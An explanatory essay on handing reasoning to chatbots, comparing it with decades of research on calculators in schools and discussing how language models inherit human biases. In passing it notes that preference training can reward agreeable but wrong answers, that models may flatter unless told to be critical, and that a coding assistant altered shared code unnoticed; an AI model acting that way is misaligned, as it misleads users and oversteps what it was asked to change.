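# Handing reasoning to generative AI, and the human biases that AI learns from text

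## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code in response to a request. Its best-known forms are chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) cites estimates that more than a billion people already use generative AI, for purposes ranging from essay writing to life advice. People use it in place of looking things up, and sometimes in place of thinking. Psychologists, teachers and doctors have begun to ask what happens to people's own reasoning when a machine does more of it. A related question is how far people should trust the machine's reasoning, given that it learned from human writing.

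Suppose a man has a job offer that pays more but would mean a longer commute and leaving colleagues he likes. He types the facts into a chatbot and asks whether he should accept, instead of talking it over with his wife, making a list and sleeping on it. Within seconds, the chatbot produces a page of well-ordered reasons and recommends that he take the job because it offers room to grow and staying has hidden drawbacks. He finds this convincing and accepts. When a friend asks why he moved, he gives the chatbot's reasons.

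He may have chosen well, and might have reached the same decision alone. But he did not weigh the reasons himself, and would have trouble saying what the page left out.

### How a language model comes to give advice

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that can answer questions, write and reason in words after being trained to predict text. The model handles text in small pieces, usually words or parts of words. It computes a probability for each piece that might come next, based on the text so far, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model produced the page about the job offer this way. Nobody wrote the advice in advance, or a rule for giving it. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says in its post on the *persona selection model* that companies "grow" such systems more than they program them. They do this through training, which adjusts a vast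 set of internal numbers until the output improves by some measure that changes from one stage to the next.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model processes a very large body of mostly human-written text, and at each point the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to give a higher probability to the piece of text that came next. Predicting text well requires more than knowing spelling and grammar. To continue a quarrel on a web forum, the model has to predict how that particular poster argues, including any bad arguments. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the result as a model that can simulate many characters.

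A model that has only been pretrained continues text, which may not help the user. Given the question about the job offer, it might produce three more questions from other worried employees, because forum pages often look like that. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples such as questions paired with good answers, turns the model into an assistant. Companies also use fine-tuning to give the assistant a personality, as RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes. Marks and colleagues think that training after pretraining draws out and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that the model can already simulate. If they are right, much of how a chatbot reasons comes from pretraining.

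Preference training is fine-tuning that rewards a model for answers that people prefer or are predicted to prefer. In a common version, the language model writes two answers to the same question and a person picks the better one. A second model learns from many such picks to predict people's ratings, and training then pushes the language model towards answers with high predicted ratings. Written principles can partly replace human raters. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses its constitution, a document on the values it wants Claude to have, in ranking responses. Human judgement therefore gets into a model through both the text it learns from and people's opinions about which answer is better. A rater may well prefer a clear and agreeable answer that is wrong.

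### Why people hand thinking over

Before chatbots were common, psychologists already had a name for what the man did: cognitive offloading. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, defined it as physical action that changes what information a person must process for a task, so that the task takes less mental work. Their examples include tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. Most offloading of interest here uses a tool, such as a shopping list instead of memory or a calculator instead of long division by hand.

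People hand reasoning to generative AI mainly because using the tool takes less effort than thinking. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) discusses one theory of why mental effort is unpleasant, which is that it has an opportunity cost. A mind can hold only a few things at once, so thinking about one thing leaves less room for others. The paper is about reminders, and its explanation of why people use them also includes habit and low confidence in one's own memory.

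Gilbert and colleagues describe a game that shows when offloading is sensible. A player earns 10 points for each item she remembers unaided, or a smaller number for each item she remembers with a reminder. If her memory works 55% of the time, she can expect 0.55 × 10 = 5.5 points an item without reminders. If reminders never fail, she should use them when they earn her 6 points an item, but not when they earn her 5. The man with the job offer faces a lopsided version of this choice, between a minute of typing and an evening of worry. But this kind of calculation leaves out the value of any practice he would have got for the next hard decision, and the concern about AI depends on that value being large.

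How much he hands over also matters. He could have asked the chatbot which questions people tend to forget when they change jobs, and then answered them himself. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between students who ask for a hint and carry on and those who ask for the complete solution. They do not regard offloading as harmful in itself, only when people hand over the work that the task was meant to make them practise.

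### The argument

The worry can be put as five premises and a conclusion. Here, "reasoning" means drawing conclusions from what one knows and weighing considerations for and against.

1. People offload whatever a tool does cheaply, as they did with arithmetic.
2. Generative AI makes reasoning itself cheap to offload.
3. People acquire reasoning, and keep it, by practice.
4. Unaided reasoning still matters.
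5. The models' reasoning carries biases and blind spots from human text.

Conclusion: people will reason less well, and they will adopt errors that they can no longer catch.

Premise 1 is too strong, since people do crosswords and walk to places they could drive to. The weaker claim that most people offload most of what feels like a chore is enough for the argument. It allows for people who enjoy thinking a problem through or who benefit from being able to do so.

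Asking a chatbot for reasoning takes little effort, but it is less clear whether offloading reasoning has different effects from offloading other tasks. The main reason to think it might comes from Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), who suggest in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that earlier tools took over storage and calculation but left people to compose the thought, whereas generative AI can compose it for them. They call this a hypothesis, with early and limited support.

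The claim about practice has the strongest theoretical support. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, treat skills as learned behaviours that develop with practice and fade without it. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, describes how higher skills in mathematics teaching also depend on lower ones. A student who could never compute an integral cannot judge whether someone else's answer looks plausible. If reasoning in general works this way, then letting the machine do the routine work and keeping the judgement for people is bad advice for beginners, because they develop judgement by doing the routine work. Osano leaves open whether this order is a fixed fact about learning or a result of how schools have taught.

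It is also unclear what counts as practice. The man who hands over his career decision may spend the same week arguing about a budget at work and about football with his brother. If reasoning is one general skill, those arguments give him plenty of practice. But if it is a bundle of narrower skills, he may not be practising the one he needs for weighing up his own life. Cash and colleagues distinguish skills from basic cognitive abilities, such as working memory and selective attention, and suggest that offloading may harm only the particular skills people offload.

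Premise 4 is a value judgement. Without it, the other premises describe a change but give no reason to be concerned about it. People may need to reason without the tool, check its output, or justify a decision in their own words. Gilbert and colleagues, however, think that fears of mental decline from older tools are overstated, and they point out that refusing a good tool also does harm. For example, an older person who gives up reminders to keep her memory fit will forget things she need not have forgotten. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) propose asking whether the person would endorse the reliance on reflection. Someone who wants a piece of code may not want to learn to write it. It is less clear that the man would endorse relying on AI to decide where to work.

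Premise 5 needs two definitions. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a stated standard of good reasoning, such as logic, probability or consistency. Turning down a job offer because of the ten years already spent at the old firm is an example, if the standard is that only future consequences should count. A blind spot is an error or omission that the sources share, so that nothing in them corrects it. For example, if people who regret changing jobs seldom write about it, written accounts of job changes will overrepresent the happy ones, and reading more of these accounts will not correct the imbalance.

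Askell and colleagues expect Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, because so much of its training text is human. This is a weaker claim than the premise. A model learns from the mistakes in human writing, but also from logic textbooks, statistical manuals and people correcting each other. Later training may also remove a bias or add one. The premise therefore needs to be assessed separately for each bias, since it could be true of some and false of others.

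### One conclusion or two

The predictions that people will reason less well and that they will adopt errors are separate, and either could come true without the other. If a chatbot's advice were always excellent, the man might consult it for thirty years and lose whatever skill he had at hard decisions without ever acting on an error. Or he might keep that skill by arguing with colleagues all day, but be tired on the evening the offer arrives and accept a biased answer without looking at it closely. Shaw and Nave call this kind of acceptance cognitive surrender, which *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) distinguishes from handing over a narrow subtask.

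The prediction that reasoning will weaken rests on the premises about offloading and practice, and would hold even if the models had no biases. The prediction that people will adopt the models' errors needs the premise about bias and an unlisted assumption that people let the errors through. The phrase "can no longer catch" links the two predictions, because catching an error takes skill. In *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Greengrass (2026) describes how a doctor might stop exercising that skill. A doctor who hands over recalling or ranking diagnoses can also stop judging whether the reasoning is adequate and fits the patient. Greengrass calls this metacognitive offloading, where metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking.

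If a model's bias came from people, the person asking may share it and may never have been able to spot the resulting error. This complicates the words "no longer". A man inclined to overvalue the years he has already put into a job would not have spotted that mistake in a chatbot's answer even at his sharpest, so losing skill makes no difference to this error. Weaker reasoning does harm when it makes him miss errors he would once have noticed. If he had asked his wife, she might have noticed others.

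### Three meanings of "erosion"

People who say that AI erodes thinking may mean that users think less while doing a task, that learners never acquire a skill, or that skilled people lose a skill they had. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

The evening of the job offer is an example of thinking less on a task. Nearly all offloading involves this, and it is usually the reason people offload. By itself, it does not imply a lasting change in what a person can do without help.

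Beginners who rely on AI risk never acquiring a skill, which medical writers call never-skilling. A nineteen-year-old who puts every decision to a chatbot, from her first flat onwards, could reach thirty without ever having worked one through. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026), which concerns trainee doctors, compares this to learning to drive with the autopilot always on. Because such people never had the skill, researchers can't look for a decline and must instead compare them with similar people who learned without the tool.

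Deskilling, in the strict sense, is losing a skill one already had. To show it, a researcher needs to know how well people did the task before the tool arrived and how well they do it after the tool is taken away. Their results while using the tool can't establish this because, as Osano points out about examinations, those results mix the person's competence with the machine's help. Unaided performance is the relevant measure for learners as well as for experienced people.

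Greengrass adds mis-skilling, a possibility related to the worry about bias, in which a person takes an AI's errors into his own later reasoning. Someone who has absorbed a chatbot's way of weighing job offers may later advise his friends without the chatbot, fluently but with a mistake in every answer. Measuring how much or how readily he thinks would not reveal this, so a test would need answers checked independently of the AI.

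## What calculators did to arithmetic

Pocket calculators took over work that schools had spent years teaching children to do in their heads and on paper. Researchers have since tested many pupils on arithmetic, some with calculators and some without, so calculators are the best-documented precedent for handing mental work to a machine. People who want to calm fears about AI often cite them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called the arrival of AI in schools a more extreme version of the same adjustment. *The calculator analogy*, by Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, quotes his remark and disputes it.

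### The fears of the 1970s

In 1974 a calculator that could only add, subtract, multiply and divide cost nearly $50, and very few classrooms had one (Ellington, 2000, *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes*). That year the editorial panel of *The Mathematics Teacher*, an American journal, put seven propositions to a sample of teachers, mathematicians and laypeople, and published the answers as *Computational Skill Is Passe* (1974). Of those who replied, 84% thought that many workers and consumers still needed to do arithmetic quickly and accurately, and 72% opposed giving every seventh-grader a calculator. Some objected to the cost, and others feared that students would use calculators as a crutch or that their minds would get lazy. But 96% expected calculators to allow more realistic problems in class.

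By 1976 some calculators cost as little as $8. *Calculators in the Classroom* (Pendleton, 1975) reported that critics were already warning that children would be unable to count if their batteries died. That warning was about being caught without a calculator. The research that followed provides little evidence about the much larger claim that doing less arithmetic makes the mind lazy and weakens thinking in general.

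### Testing pupils with and without the device

Most of that research compared classes that used calculators with classes that studied the same material without them. Researchers combine these comparisons using meta-analysis, which converts each result to a common scale called an effect size: the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. If the calculator group averages 5 points more on a test with a standard deviation of 10, the effect size is 0.5.

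In *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, Hembree (1984) pooled 529 effect sizes from 79 reports and published the results with Donald Dessart in 1986. When calculators accompanied ordinary teaching, the average student's pencil-and-paper skills improved, both in plain exercises and in problem solving. The exception was Grade 4 (ages nine to ten), where sustained use appeared to damage basic skills. The loss was slight and showed up in computation among pupils of average ability, who still did better at problem solving than their classmates without calculators.

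Ellington repeated the analysis with 53 studies from 1984 to 2000, and her version published in 2003 pooled 54. On tests that allowed calculators, pupils who had learned with them did better than those who had not, in every grade and at every level of ability. On tests that barred calculators, low-ability pupils and high school students of average ability who had learned with them still did better. Pupils of average ability up to Grade 8, and high-ability pupils of all ages, computed about as well as those who had never used calculators in class.

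The measured effect of calculators depends heavily on whether the test allows them. *Computation Skills, Calculators, and Achievement Gaps* (Loveless, 2004) reports a mean effect size of 0.43 across thirteen studies of computation that allowed calculators in the test. If scores follow the usual bell curve, the average pupil in the calculator group outscored about two-thirds of the other group. In fifteen studies that barred calculators from the test, the mean was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero. Loveless explains that either rule can mislead, because allowing calculators may reward pupils for being quick with the buttons, while barring them may penalise pupils for losing a tool that was part of how they learned.

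The test without calculators is better evidence of whether a tool weakens its users, because it measures unaided performance. On that test, pupils who had used calculators computed no better or worse than the others. However, these pupils were still having arithmetic lessons. The studies mostly show what happens when schools add calculators to practice, whereas the worry about AI is that people will stop practising.

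Loveless cautions that fewer than a fifth of the studies in Ellington's 2003 analysis included pupils in Grade 4 or below, the years in which schools teach basic arithmetic. The reassuring average therefore comes mainly from pupils who could already add and multiply. Ellington herself advised teachers in the early grades to reserve calculators for experimenting and developing concepts.

### Learning to calculate first

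An experiment with third-graders suggests why the early years might differ. Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Alexander Kmicikewycz, both then at Vanderbilt University, had some pupils spend a class period working out multiplication answers while others read the answers off a calculator. On a test afterwards, pupils who knew few multiplication facts did better if they had worked the answers out, Vanderbilt University (2008) reported. For those who already knew some, using the calculator made no difference to their scores. Pupils who used it also got through more problems with fewer errors, according to Cavanagh (2008), in *The Calculator Question*.

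One class period is a short trial, and a bad result in one grade out of thirteen could be a fluke, but the two findings are consistent. A child who already knows 7 × 8 loses little by using a calculator, while one who doesn't skips the work that would teach her the answer. Many teachers in the 1970s had reached the same view without experiments, and told Pendleton that the basics should come first.

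How teachers used the device also mattered. Voinea and colleagues reviewed four meta-analyses of calculators and other computers in mathematics teaching, and concluded that gains were largest in courses designed around the technology, where pupils explored ideas with it, and smaller in classes that used it only for drills or checking answers. Gains were also larger in schools where teachers had more support. The Education Endowment Foundation's *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators* now advises British primary schools to use calculators regularly but not every day, and to make sure that pupils still know their number facts.

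### What the school studies left out

The meta-analyses mostly pooled tests of computation and problem solving, along with questionnaires about attitudes. They provide little evidence on mental arithmetic or on whether pupils check an answer before writing it down, and they do not establish whether skills last. Ellington found too few data on retention for a statistically significant result, and could not analyse transfer, the use of a skill on new kinds of problem.

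National test scores give a rough picture of the longer-term trend. Loveless examined computation questions that American pupils answered without calculators between 1982 and 1999. Nine-year-olds improved at addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in the 1980s, when nearly every home had a calculator, but got worse at all four in the 1990s. Seventeen-year-olds' accuracy with fractions rose from 66.9% to 75.8% and then fell to 55.5%, although they continued to improve at percentages.

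The rise in the 1980s is evidence that access to calculators does not by itself ruin arithmetic. In 1989 the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics, whose standards most states copied, recommended calculators from kindergarten onwards and less computation on paper. The later fall may have happened because pupils used calculators more, because teachers drilled them less, or for some other reason. The scores are not enough to tell which, and they are based on few questions, only twelve for the seventeen-year-olds.

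More recent studies have linked habitual calculator use to weaker mathematical skill. This could be because calculators weaken skill or because weaker students use them more. A controlled experiment on a whole generation is no longer possible, since almost everyone now has a calculator.

### Rigged calculators

In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) tested whether people notice when a calculator is wrong. In three experiments, American undergraduates solved problems with an on-screen calculator, thinking they were trying out a tutoring program. The calculator worked normally at first and then gave wrong answers to certain problems. The researchers counted a student as suspicious on a problem if she typed the calculation in again or entered the right answer despite the display.

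In the first experiment, 120 students used a rigged calculator that added 15% to two answers, while another 120 used an accurate one. For 1994 minus 1942, the rigged calculator showed 60 instead of 52. Some students got this problem as a plain subtraction and others as a question about a grandmother's age. The second experiment, with 120 new students, raised the error to 120%, which made the grandmother 114. It also included two errors that broke basic rules of arithmetic, such as a negative answer to −9 × −7. The third, with 122 students, repeated the second but offered good performers a chance to win a $5 gift card. The table gives the share of calculator users who showed suspicion on each problem.

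| Problem | 15% error | 120% error | 120% error, with prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 minus 1942, or the grandmother's age | 21% | 61% | 55% |
| 6,766 divided by 12, or the cost of a course credit | 7% | 15% | 30% |
| −9 × −7, shown with the wrong sign | – | 58% | 39% |
| 0.5 × 0.9, shown as 3.45 | – | 26% | 38% |

Only 4 of the 120 students with a rigged calculator in the first experiment mentioned any suspicion when asked for feedback at the end. That is partly understandable, because the calculator's answer of 60 was a believable age. But most students who used the calculator to multiply two numbers below 1 also accepted its answer of 3.45, which is harder to excuse.

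Students with higher numeracy (a better grasp of numbers and how to use them) were more likely to notice errors in all three experiments, but they were no less likely to use the calculator, even for easy sums. Putting a problem in concrete terms made no detectable difference when the errors were small, but helped a good deal when they were large. LaCour and colleagues explain this by distinguishing deliberate checking, which students rarely do, from having their attention caught by something odd, such as the number 114 when it is given as a grandmother's age.

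The prize did not make students more suspicious overall, but it seems to have made them try harder, since they scored better on the other mathematics questions. A small chance of $5 is a weak incentive, and a stronger one might work better. The researchers also made the calculator wait four seconds before answering, hoping that students would estimate in the meantime, but this had no detectable effect either.

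Mark LaCour told Times Higher Education's *Students fail to spot simple calculator errors* (2019) that today's students have had less practice doing simple sums by hand than earlier generations. That may be true, but the experiments had no older group for comparison, so they cannot show that growing up with calculators made students careless. In an experiment published in 1980, students and adults who were good at estimating checked their estimates on a rigged calculator and usually accepted its wrong answers, even though the adults had learned arithmetic before pocket calculators existed. People may therefore trust a calculator because calculators have nearly always been right, even if their own skills have not declined.

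That trust is also reasonable up to a point. A working calculator makes almost no mistakes of its own, and someone who rechecked every sum would lose the time it saves. But people press wrong keys and choose wrong operations, and the wrong answer looks no different on the display from a right one. The user needs a rough idea of the right answer to catch the error.

### The argument from earlier tools

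Calculators are one example in a longer argument that people have always feared new aids to thinking and have always been wrong. The argument often begins with Plato's *Phaedrus*, from the fourth century BC, in which Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who warned that writing would make people forgetful because they would rely on marks outside themselves. Voinea and colleagues mention similar fears about the abacus, logarithmic tables and the slide rule. By the 1980s some teachers were defending the slide rule against the calculator. In a newspaper article that Boing Boing's *Moral panic article from 1984 about the demise of slide rules* (2023) reproduces, the science teacher John Strack praised the slide rule for showing the relationships between numbers and asked what students would do when their calculators' batteries ran out.

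This history gives a good reason to discount alarm as evidence. If people are alarmed by harmful and harmless tools alike, their alarm about AI should neither raise nor lower anyone's estimate of the danger. It therefore doesn't support the inference people draw from this history, that AI will do little harm because each earlier tool caused alarm and little of value disappeared.

The argument that AI is safe also depends on the premise that people lost little each time, and there is little evidence for that. Nobody tested Greek memories before and after writing spread. People who never had a skill can't easily judge its value, so it proves little that few people today mind being unable to recite a long poem from memory. Calculators are the main case in which the effects were measured, and nine-year-olds may have been an exception to the claim that little was lost.

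The historian Bronwen Everill raises another objection in *Once It Was Pocket Calculators Altering the Teaching of Math* (Everill, 2025). She warns of survivorship bias, the error of judging from the cases that lasted. People look back at a technology that succeeded and take its success as proof that the critics were wrong. Her account of how calculators succeeded does little to support that view. Teachers wanted a device with limits, and Texas Instruments worked with them to supply one. Its TI-84 Plus graphing calculator has hardly changed since 2004, and exams allow it partly because it cannot go online.

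Teachers' fears also shaped how schools used calculators. Ellington notes that in the early 1980s fewer than a fifth of American elementary teachers let pupils use them in mathematics lessons. Many who did taught the basics first. The good results come from schools that took the danger seriously, so they are a reason to take similar precautions with AI.

The evidence on calculators supports a more limited prediction, that people who learn a skill first and keep practising it can use a machine for the same work without getting measurably worse at it. Whether this holds for reasoning depends on how similar reasoning is to arithmetic. Someone using a calculator still has to decide which calculation to do, but a chatbot can make that decision too.

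## How reasoning differs from calculation

Kelly and Burkell (2025) recall in *A new kind of cognitive tool* that Sam Altman has also called ChatGPT "a calculator for words". If the comparison is accurate, the mostly reassuring evidence on calculators should apply to chatbots too. Critics have proposed several differences between the two. Some are real but temporary, and others would remain even if the models stopped making mistakes.

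### Who sets up the problem

Voinea and colleagues divide work with a tool into three stages. A person gives the tool an input, the tool transforms it, and the person interprets and checks the output. In their example, a group of friends uses a calculator to split a bill. The calculator does only the middle stage, adding and dividing. The friends have to work out which numbers to add, what counts as the total, and why they should divide and not subtract, and afterwards someone has to check whether the answer makes sense.

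Judging a news story has the same stages. Suppose a woman reads that burglaries in her town doubled last year. She first works out what she needs to know, such as who counted the burglaries and how many there were the year before, since a rise from three to six is also a doubling. Next she weighs what she finds. Perhaps the police figures did double, but the police also changed how they record break-ins. Finally she decides how far to believe the story and whether to buy a better lock.

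A calculator could help her with one small part of this, dividing one year's figure by another's. If she pastes the headline into a chatbot and asks whether it is true, she can get a verdict, reasons and advice about locks. But she has then left the choice of which questions matter to the model, and she may never learn that there was one about recording.

She could instead ask it only for the police figures, just as a writer can use a chatbot only to proofread. Calculator users can also get someone else to set up the problem, and Voinea and colleagues accept that students sometimes leave that to their classmates. But their argument is about what a tool makes easy. A writer who expects a spellchecker to catch her mistakes may pay less attention to spelling as she drafts, even though it doesn't stop her learning to spell. Similarly, when one device can do all three stages, handing over the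 whole problem takes no more effort than handing over part of it, and often less, because the user has to think about the problem to pick out a part.

Data from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, suggest that many students hand the whole problem to a chatbot. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* compared two kinds of exercise across 3.2 million records from 2015 to 2025. In word problems, much of the work is turning a story into an equation, and a student can paste the entire story into a chatbot. Graph problems required students to read and adjust a graph on the screen, which was much harder to hand over. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 26.9% among college students and 31.3% among high school students. Ten- and eleven-year-olds showed no detectable change. In a separate set of placement tests, the same gap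 appeared only among students who took the test unsupervised.

Study times don't show which stage a student skipped. But students had owned pocket calculators for decades, and those calculators could not set up a word problem for them.

### Whether anyone can check the answer

An arithmetic question has one right answer. The product of 17 and 23 is 391, whoever asks. But people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether four friends should split a bill equally when one of them had only soup.

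However, many reasoning questions do have a right answer, such as whether the burglaries doubled. Asking whether a person can check the answer is therefore more useful than asking whether the task counts as reasoning or calculation. A task is checkable if someone can test its answers without relying on human opinion, as with a formal proof or a program that comes with tests.

In *LLMs are not calculators* (2025), the computer scientist Daniel Jackson explains that checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. For example, in the formula "P and (not P or Q)", each letter stands for a statement that is true or false. Finding values that make such a formula true generally requires trying every combination. There are 2 × 2 = 4 combinations for two letters, but more than a billion for thirty. Checking a proposed answer only requires putting it into the formula, so even someone who could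 never have found the answer can confirm it. Here, if P and Q are both true, then both halves of the formula are true, so the answer works.

Much of what people ask chatbots is harder to check than a calculation, partly because an answer can be wrong by leaving something out. Jackson asked GPT-5.1 whether adding a number to a phone book and then removing it always leaves the phone book as it was. It does not if the number was already there. In one run the model missed this case. In another it found the case, but only after listing conditions that it wrongly presented as sufficient. A reader could have checked every sentence of the first answer and found no errors.

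A calculator's wrong answer is sometimes obviously absurd, like the grandmother aged 114, but bad advice about a job offer seldom is. A page of advice to accept the job and a page of advice to refuse it can both look sensible.

### Exactness

A calculator gives the same result each time someone presses the same keys, but a language model picks its words by probability, so it may give different answers to the same question. Voinea and colleagues add that a calculator's answer will be right if the user has set up the problem correctly, whereas a model can give a misleading answer even to a well-posed question. In December 2025, *Semantic Deception* reported that language models struggled even with simple addition when the symbols had misleading associations.

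This difference is shrinking quickly. Models now solve many hard problems in mathematics and programming, and a chatbot can multiply numbers by running a calculator program instead of predicting the digits. In his essay, Jackson mentioned a hope that models might one day write proofs that others could confirm step by step, and models now write proofs that software checks. A tool that gives the same answer each time can also be wrong. The rigged calculators in the experiments by LaCour and colleagues gave every student the same wrong answer.

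AI models have improved most on questions whose answers can be checked. Software can verify a proof but not that someone should take a job. Still, resting the case against the calculator comparison on the models' errors would be a mistake, because the case would have to be dropped as errors became rare, and by then people might have handed over much more of their thinking.

### A tool that can also do the checking

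Jackson points out that estimating was always a separate ability from computing, and calculators never replaced it. A student who enters 6,766 ÷ 12 can still reason that 7,200 divided by 12 is 600, so the answer must be somewhat less. If she distrusts a chatbot's answer, though, she can ask the chatbot to check it. A second attempt sometimes catches a mistake, but it may also repeat the original oversight.

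People who hand reasoning to AI may be less able to judge the result. *Metacognitive disengagement and knowledge innovation quality in human–AI collaboration* proposes that people monitor their thinking by noticing its intermediate steps. On this account, someone who did not choose the sources or build the outline has no such steps to review.

Kelly and Burkell explain why the usual defence of calculators may not extend to generative AI. They use Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks educational goals, with recall near the bottom and analysis, evaluation and creation near the top. Pupils who use calculators may get worse at arithmetic, a low-ranking skill, but this is a reasonable trade because they gain time for harder problems that exercise the higher ones. A chatbot can do the higher-ranking work too, so a student who hands that over may have nothing more demanding to spend the time on.

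The philosopher Cody Turner is more hopeful. He argues that people who use such tools responsibly can save their perseverance for intellectual goals they value more. This is easy to accept for spelling. In *Are students outsourcing the wrong tasks to AI?* (Times Higher Education, 2025), a philosopher writes that he wants his work to be clear and rigorous but does not value spelling for its own sake. Turner's argument only works if there is some thinking people would rather do themselves, and they then do it.

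Cash and colleagues argue that offloading harms particular skills more than basic abilities. If they are right, even a tool with broad uses may cause only narrow losses. They note that people who train on a mental task get better at that task without becoming better thinkers in general. If so, giving up that practice may also do little harm to general ability.

### Reasons that come with the answer

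Taggart Tech's *It's Not a Damned Calculator* (2025) observes that nobody can hand in a calculator's bare answer, such as 4.8, as homework. A model's output can pass as a finished essay or legal brief even if the person submitting it understands none of it. Voinea and colleagues also think that polished text encourages people to treat an answer as complete. They connect this with the illusion of explanatory depth, which is people's tendency to believe they understand complicated things far better than they do. One cause is that people confuse what they know with what they can look up as they go along. A chatbot that can explain almost anything on request could make this confusion more common.

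But bare numbers persuade people too. The rigged calculators misled many students without giving any reasons. Reasons can even protect readers by giving them something to disagree with. If a chatbot recommends a job because it offers room to grow, a man three years from retirement can see that the reason does not apply to him.

So it is not clear that people trust fluent reasons more than numbers, but fluent reasons make it harder for a person to notice that he has not thought something through. Someone who has copied a number from a calculator will notice this as soon as a friend asks him to explain it. The man with the job offer could answer when his friend asked why he moved, because the chatbot had given him a reason.

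Companies can change how much of this happens. Voinea and colleagues suggest offering study modes that give hints instead of full answers, and prompting users to state the strongest objection to what they have just read.

### Whose priorities the answer reflects

Suppose the man scores each job out of 10 for pay, commute and colleagues. The new job gets 9, 3 and 4, and the old one gets 5, 7 and 8. If pay counts for 60% of the decision and the other two for 20% each, the new job scores 0.6 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.8, and the old one scores 6.0. If pay counts for 40% and the others for 30% each, the new job scores 5.7 and the old one 6.5. The recommendation reverses even though the facts about the jobs are the same.

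A calculator gets both sums right, but the man has to choose the percentages himself. The chatbot's page contained no percentages, but by recommending the job for its room to grow, it ranked growth above the commute. That ranking could have come from the text the model learned from, from raters' preferences or from the company's instructions. The man could have told the chatbot his own priorities, but only if he already knew them, and people often discover what they care about by struggling with a decision.

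Jackson suggests that a model can give more objective feedback than friends and colleagues because it has no personal stake or point of view, provided the user tells it to be critical and not to flatter. This is plausible for finding weak arguments in an essay, but less plausible for deciding how much an hour on the train matters, because that question has no objective answer.

Human advisers also have their own priorities. The man's wife might want him home by six, but he knows that about her and can allow for it, while he has little idea what a chatbot's priorities are. She also advises only him, whereas a popular chatbot can push many people's decisions in the same direction. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* argues that a search engine is unlike a road or a book because a private company continues to profit from people's use of it. A company with a similar interest in a chatbot could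 influence its advice, whereas a calculator manufacturer could not influence the answer to a sum.

### Keeping control of one's own reasoning

Duncan Pritchard, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, has a more general account of why calculators and chatbots might affect people differently. It starts from extended cognition, the idea that a tool can become part of a person's thinking. *Extended virtue epistemology* (Pritchard, 2018) gives the example of a woman who uses her phone as smoothly as her own memory. The phone counts as part of her abilities only if it is integrated with the rest of her thinking. For instance, what she finds on it leads her to further thoughts, and she stops to reconsider when it conflicts with what she remembers.

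Pritchard distinguishes narrow abilities, such as mental arithmetic, from intellectual virtues, such as conscientiousness and open-mindedness, which are broad traits that guide how a person uses her abilities. A conscientious scientist, for example, double-checks her data because she wants to get things right. Tools can extend abilities, but he argues that no tool can take over a virtue, because a virtue requires a person to reflect, endorse the trait and care about the truth. A parent can train a child not to jump to conclusions, but the child has the virtue only once she endorses the habit.

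In an interview with his colleague Aaron James, Pritchard applies this to AI. He says people make themselves smarter with technology by using their higher abilities to decide what to offload and to coordinate it. They cannot offload those abilities too, because the coordination depends on them. Someone who has an AI write her essay misses the reading, reasoning and arguing that develop her intellectual virtues, and he expects those virtues to decline over time. He has titled a paper on the subject *Why Technology Doesn't Normally Make You Dumber, but Agentic AI Will*. Agentic AI means systems that carry out tasks with many steps under little direction.

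Pritchard's claim that nobody can offload a virtue follows fairly directly from how he defines one. His claim that virtues will decline is a prediction about people, which the definition doesn't support. Someone who lets a chatbot draft her reports may check them very conscientiously. Some of his earlier work also allows for a milder outcome. Carrigan (2026) quotes a summary of it in which a child who learns an ability with an abacus keeps that ability without it, while a computer remains an essential part of computer skills. Reasoning well with a chatbot could become a skill that always includes the chatbot. That dependence would matter only if people still needed to reason without one.

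Pritchard's account is still useful because it focuses on whether a person decides what to hand over and what to accept, which is different from how much she trusts the tool. *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* points out that someone can trust an AI highly and still check its answers and make the decision, while someone else can distrust it but follow it out of habit. Teaching people to be sceptical of chatbots may therefore not be enough to keep them in control.

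In Jackson's own software course, the teachers recommended a tool that let students specify exactly what information the model would work from, and advised against more automated ones such as Cursor, a coding assistant. The warning had little effect. Almost 80% of the students appear to have skipped choosing that information, and they apparently did not notice when the assistant then altered shared code that their programs depended on. This was only one course, and the students had deadlines, though most people who use chatbots at work have them too.

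### Testing the differences on other cases

If these differences explain why calculators did little harm, they should also explain the effects of other tools and advisers. The table applies four of the differences to harder cases.

| Tool or adviser | Sets up the problem? | Can the user check the answer? | Can it also do the checking? | Brings its own priorities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, for someone who can add | No | Yes, by estimating | No | No |
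| Calculator, for a child who cannot add | There is little to set up | No | No | No |
| Statistical software | Mostly not | With training | In part | A few, in its default settings |
| Satnav | Yes, after the user enters a destination | Yes, on arrival | In part | Yes, such as speed over scenery |
| Human expert | Yes | Often not | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot | Yes, if the user lets it | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |

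A calculator is exact and free of values, but if a child who cannot yet add uses one to find 7 + 8, it does the whole task for her, because the problem leaves her nothing to set up. Kelly and Burkell note that schools usually avoid this by teaching arithmetic first. Few schools have had a comparable rule that students learn to reason before they use chatbots.

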